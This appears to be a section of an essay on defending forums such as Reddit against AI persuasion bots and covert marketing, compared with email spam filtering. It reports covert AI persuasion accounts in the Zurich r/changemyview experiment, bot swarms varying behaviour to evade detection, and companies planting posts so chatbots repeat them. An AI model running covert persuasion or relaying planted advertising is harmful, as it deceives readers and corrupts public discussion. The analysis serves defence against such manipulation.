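### AI-written and manipulative

Email filters need to determine whether the recipient wants a message, not whether a person or a program wrote it. Similarly, detecting AI writing on a forum wouldn't separate bots from sincere members who use AI. Suppose that out of 100,000 posts, bots write 5,000 and sincere members use AI to write another 10,000. A perfect AI detector would flag 15,000 posts, two-thirds of them sincere.

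Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, separate how someone produced a text from the rules about which uses of AI are acceptable. They recorded every edit and AI request as 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, then tested detectors against several definitions of AI-generated text. The detectors often did well on some definitions and badly on others. One definition covers only sentences whose prompts broke a rule, which is close to what a forum would want to catch, but a forum never sees the prompts.

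Reddit doesn't ban AI writing, but moderators can ban it in their own communities, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. A total ban would hurt people who write in a second language, and it wouldn't stop campaigns that pay people to write.

### Accounts that act together

When spammers began varying their wording, email filters could still group messages by shared servers, routes and links. Forums can similarly look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

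Suppose a forum has 10,000 threads, and two accounts have each commented in 100 of them. If they chose threads at random, they would share about one, so sharing 20 would be very suspicious. But if both accounts only discuss housing, and 500 of the threads are about housing, they would share about 20 by chance. The platform therefore has to compare accounts with others that have the same interests, and look for further links such as matching sign-up details or a habit of voting for each other.

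These links can expose a political campaign that runs on a spammer's equipment. In a 2012 paper, Kurt Thomas and colleagues studied an attack on Twitter discussion of Russia's disputed December 2011 parliamentary election. About 26,000 fake accounts posted 440,000 tweets to bury the protesters' hashtags. Only 1 percent of the fake accounts' logins came from Russia, compared with 56 percent for ordinary users of the same hashtags. The accounts belonged to a pool of about 975,000 registered in similar ways, and much of the pool had nothing to do with politics.

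AI makes it easier to avoid such obvious similarities. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their style and posting times, and operators to imitate the patterns of real grassroots campaigns. Real campaigns can also look coordinated, because thousands of people may post about the same event within an hour. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect detection to make manipulation more expensive and riskier, but not to stop it.

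The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview supports this view. According to the researchers, Reddit caught 21 of their 34 accounts within the first two weeks, but the remaining 13 were enough to finish the experiment. Together they posted only 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments, which left little activity to analyze.

### Reddit's campaign against covert marketing

In July 2026 Reddit announced that it was using language models to find coordinated fake behavior and artificial hype that its older systems had missed. Its main targets were companies that plant posts for chatbots to repeat. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that the improved systems caught 25,000 posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Reddit said it was catching more because its tools had improved, not because there was meaningfully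 more spam.

Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that the systems prevented 23 million views of spam a day. If that figure covers the same posts and comments, each would have had about 920 views. The earlier assumption of 100 readers per planted comment may therefore be too low for the posts marketers care about, although people who view a post in a feed don't necessarily read it carefully.

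Reddit's main claim is that users saw 20 percent less spam. The Star reports this as a drop from a year earlier, and Engadget as a drop from the previous three months. Either way, users still saw about 80 percent as much spam as before, not counting spam that Reddit failed to recognize. Social Media Today reports that false positives fell by more than 40 percent, while Engadget reports a fall of that size in users' exposure to harmful content. Reddit may have reported both, but neither figure shows how many real people its filters still silence.

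Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency helps brands get into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of the agency's posts. Some posts had appeared in ChatGPT's answers within a day, so removing them later may not have undone the benefit. Her solution was to keep posting so that new content would be there when Reddit deleted the old.

She also said that some customers in niche industries had benefited from creating and moderating their own subreddits. Email has no real equivalent, since a spammer can't control the recipient's spam filter. Volunteer moderators made more than 52 percent of all removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025. A company that controls a community can leave up praise it planted and delete the complaints.

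Honest moderators have less evidence to work with than Reddit does. In Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, moderators describe covert marketing by accounts with established histories, some belonging to real people who may be getting paid. One called the work of spotting it "pattern recognition". They also worry about punishing genuine users. PPC Land reports that Reddit made moderation harder by letting users hide their posting history, which protects people from harassment but which bot farms used to avoid detection.

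### Reputations that anyone can buy

Sender reputation works in email because recipients report mail they don't want, and a spammer can't easily sell to millions of people without annoying many of them. Forums have their own versions, such as an account's age and its *karma*, the score a Reddit account earns from other users' votes. A persuasion bot can earn karma with helpful answers and jokes for months before it promotes anything, and the people it then persuades have no reason to report it.

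People can also buy an account that already has a history. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of 4 cents each. Some sellers advertised "pre-aged" accounts that were months old and had unique biographies. Buyers wanted these because Twitter would disable a new account on weak evidence but needed much stronger evidence against an older one. This leniency protected real users, but it also gave old accounts a resale value.

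The purchased accounts showed how the sellers' software worked. It reused patterns in names and email addresses, skipped sign-up steps that real people took, and sometimes completed the form within a second. Thomas and colleagues turned these signs into a filter and ran it on the past year's registrations. The filter found several million accounts, many of which hadn't yet sent spam, and Twitter suspended them. The researchers estimate this removed 95 percent of the fake accounts these sellers had registered.

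They then went shopping again.

| When they bought accounts | Accounts bought | Already suspended on arrival | Cost of a working account at 4 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the purge | 14,067 | 90% | 40 cents |
| Two weeks later | 6,879 | 54% | 9 cents |

One large seller temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts, but prices didn't noticeably rise, and within two weeks the sellers had working accounts again. The last column is based on the assumption that buyers got no replacements for dead accounts, though many sellers offered them for 48 hours.

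The purge appears to have harmed very few real users. The owners of only 8 in 10,000 suspended accounts asked Twitter to restore them, and Twitter judged that 93 percent of those requests came from fraudsters. Some real owners may have given up without asking. The purge didn't use what the accounts had posted, yet few filters that do examine content come close to its accuracy.

Like the botnet shutdowns, the purge had a large effect that faded as the sellers adapted. Thomas and colleagues recommended checking accounts continuously as people sign up, before anyone can stockpile them. Reddit now says it checks for suspicious signs when an account is created. That should work best against sellers who register accounts in bulk. It won't catch someone who buys a real person's ten-year-old account, or a company that slowly builds up a dozen of its own.

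### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Email authentication stops spammers from forging another domain's address. Forgery is rarely a problem on forums, because users have to log in. The problem there is *sockpuppets*, accounts that pose as independent people while someone else runs them, often many at once. The proposed remedy is *proof of personhood*, a check that an account belongs to a distinct person, ideally without revealing who that is.

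In one common design, an issuer such as a government office or a company checks each person once, perhaps with an identity document or an eye scan, and makes sure it hasn't already given them a credential. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer digitally signs a scrambled version of it without seeing the number.

When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to produce a code. It sends the forum this code and a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the issuer signed the secret number behind the code. The forum learns that a new, distinct person has joined, but not who it is.

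If the same person tries to open a second account on the same forum, the phone produces the same code and the forum can refuse. The code depends on the forum's name, so another forum gets a different one. The two forums can't tell that they share a member, and the issuer doesn't find out which forums the person joined.

This would make it possible to count people again. A campaign with ten employees, which might otherwise run 10,000 accounts, would get ten accounts and ten votes, however good its AI is. A reader who sees 300 accounts supporting a proposal would know that about 300 people are behind them.

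But the check can't show who wrote a comment. Each of the ten employees can paste in whatever a bot writes, and ten very persuasive accounts may be enough in a small forum. A campaign can also pay strangers to lend it their credentials. If each charged $20 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $20,000 a month, which is too much for most peptide sellers but not for a national political campaign. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that a black market had appeared in China for credentials from World ID, which scans people's eyes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check periodically, mainly so that criminals can't keep using hijacked accounts.

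Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that biometric checks threaten privacy. Dissidents and whistleblowers may not dare to rely on a system's promise of anonymity. If a government is the only issuer, it could shut its critics out of every forum by refusing them credentials. Having several issuers would reduce this danger, but one person could get a credential from each unless the issuers compared their records.

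In March 2026 Reddit introduced a much weaker check. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* says it applies only in "rare" cases, when an account seems automated, and that Reddit may restrict an account that fails. One warning sign is how quickly the account writes. Users can pass with Face ID or a *passkey*, a login key stored on their device, which they typically unlock with a face, a finger or a PIN. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* reports Reddit's promise that it won't learn the user's real identity and that the verification service won't learn the username.

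Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Face ID "just proves there's a person there" (Engadget, *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*), but it doesn't prove that each account belongs to a different person. If a check took ten seconds, one employee could approve 1,000 accounts in under three hours. The checks would still inconvenience an operator who wants everything automated, and their limited scope means most users wouldn't have to take them. Reddit was also considering World ID, which would come closer to checking for distinct people but would require much more from users.

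Reddit introduced an "[App]" label for permitted automated accounts at the same time. The label helps readers recognize bots whose operators disclose them, but operators of covert bots won't apply for it.

### Fees, limits and closed groups

Postage for email never caught on, partly because every provider would have had to adopt it and every honest sender would have had to pay. A forum has one owner, who can charge for accounts. MetaFilter, a discussion site, has charged new members $5 since 2004. In 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest symbolic subscription fees.

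A refundable deposit would be fairer to honest users. Suppose each new member deposits $5 and loses it if the forum bans them as a bot. If the forum wrongly bans one honest member in 1,000, the average honest member loses half a cent. Reddit caught 21 of the Zurich accounts, so their operator would have lost $105. Spread over the roughly 1,700 comments that the forum's moderators reported, that would raise the estimated cost of a comment from 10 cents to about 16.

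A $5 deposit would discourage marginal advertisers but not a determined political campaign. Honest people would also have to hand over their payment details, which may bother them more than the $5. If the forum kept forfeited deposits, it would make money whenever it wrongly penalised someone.

Sending limits hurt email spammers badly because they needed millions of messages to make a sale. The Zurich accounts each posted about once a day, so a limit of five comments a day would not have affected them. The same limit would matter more to the two rivals in the earlier contest for a $1 million prize, who each wanted to post 2.5 million comments. Over a 30-day campaign, each would need almost 17,000 accounts. Buying that many is easy today, so a posting limit works best combined with proof of personhood. Each rival would then have to find almost 17,000 real people willing to lend their credentials,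 which would be much harder.

Some forums require new users to have an invitation from a member. Lobsters, a site where programmers discuss links, publishes a tree showing who invited whom. If several accounts turn out to be fake, moderators can see who let them in. This system is like sender reputation in email, except that members risk their own standing when they vouch for a newcomer. A bot could still get an invitation by spending months befriending members, but it could not easily get 10,000.

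Invitations also keep out honest strangers. Schroeder and colleagues note that private groups can be safer and have better norms, but that their members may meet fewer opposing views and that moderation passes into private hands. It would be hard for an invitation-only r/changemyview to serve its members, who go there to hear from people they don't already know.

Platforms can also restrict technical access. Reddit announced that it would end its RSS feeds, which let people follow a forum from another program without visiting the site, on November 13, 2026. It blamed "automated abuse" and large-scale scraping (copying the site's contents by machine). *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's message to feed users: "There is no replacement". Reddit also plans to end public access in March 2027 to the interface that lets outside programs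 read and post, and to limit the older version of its website to people who have used it recently.

Some of the people affected helped run the forums. Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, collects complaints from moderators who used the feeds in their work, and from a developer, Jeff Johnson, who said he would have to close his customer support forum. Johnson doubted Reddit's explanation, because Reddit already limited how often programs could load the feeds and could have tightened those limits. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, is also skeptical. Huffman said the company's wider restrictions were meant to improve users' experience, strengthen the advertising business and protect against scraping, but Heer found only two of these reasons believable.

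These restrictions are mainly about who can copy Reddit's data, so persuasion bots are at most part of the reason for them. But the restrictions could make manipulation harder to study, because an outside researcher looking for accounts that act together needs to collect a great many posts, just as a scraper does.

### Readers' own AI

Email providers filter messages in the recipient's interest because they want to keep that recipient as a customer. A company that runs a forum has a conflicting incentive, since it also earns money from the activity it is supposed to filter. Readers could get closer to the protection they have with email by using their own AI to choose which comments they see.

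This is already technically possible. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues described a browser extension that used a language model to reorder people's feeds on X, without X's cooperation. They tested it on 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. When the extension moved down posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, people felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. When it showed people more of these posts, they felt colder by a similar amount. So a reader's filter can work, but whoever chooses its settings can also influence the reader.

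Such a filter would still have to recognize a persuasion bot. *Humanized but Still True?* cites an early study in which ChatGPT missed most of the AI text it was shown but seldom mistook human text for AI text. Newer models may do better, but an assistant reading one thread can't see the sign-up details and logins that expose a network of accounts, because only the platform has that data.

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms share what they find through optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let each reader hide them. The shields could score posts on the reader's own device to protect privacy. Readers' anonymous reports could also feed a shared warning system, but a swarm could file false reports against its opponents and vouch for its own posts.

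An assistant can also check claims instead of accounts, but its mistakes may matter as much as its successes. In a 2024 paper, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's judgments of news headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified about 90 percent of the false headlines, but on average people became no better at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. The paper tested a 2023 model, and later ones are more accurate. Still, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news.

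A reader could ask an assistant for the best case against a comment instead of a verdict on it. The COVID-19 debate experiment gives this some support, since people judged claims more accurately after hearing two AIs argue. Asking for the opposing case would also help in threads where one side has posted most of the comments. But it only works if the reader wants to hear the other side and the assistant will argue it.

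Planted posts can also reach readers through AI assistants. According to The Star, Cornell Tech researchers found that users can manipulate the results of AI research tools through what they post. Someone who stops reading Reddit because of covert advertising and asks a chatbot instead may get the same advertising in its answer, without the replies from members who doubted it.

If most people rely on assistants from a few companies, those companies will have as much power over forums as Google and Microsoft have over email. Someone who thinks an email was wrongly filtered can check the spam folder. An assistant that summarizes a 400-comment thread may leave no record of what it omitted, so the reader would have to read the thread to find out which arguments are missing. The secretly slanted assistant that Velez and colleagues tested had to wait for its subject to come up, but an assistant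 that summarizes political threads would not.

If each reader's assistant filters out different comments, readers also see different versions of the same thread, so someone who posts a correction can't know whether the people who saw the original claim will see the reply.
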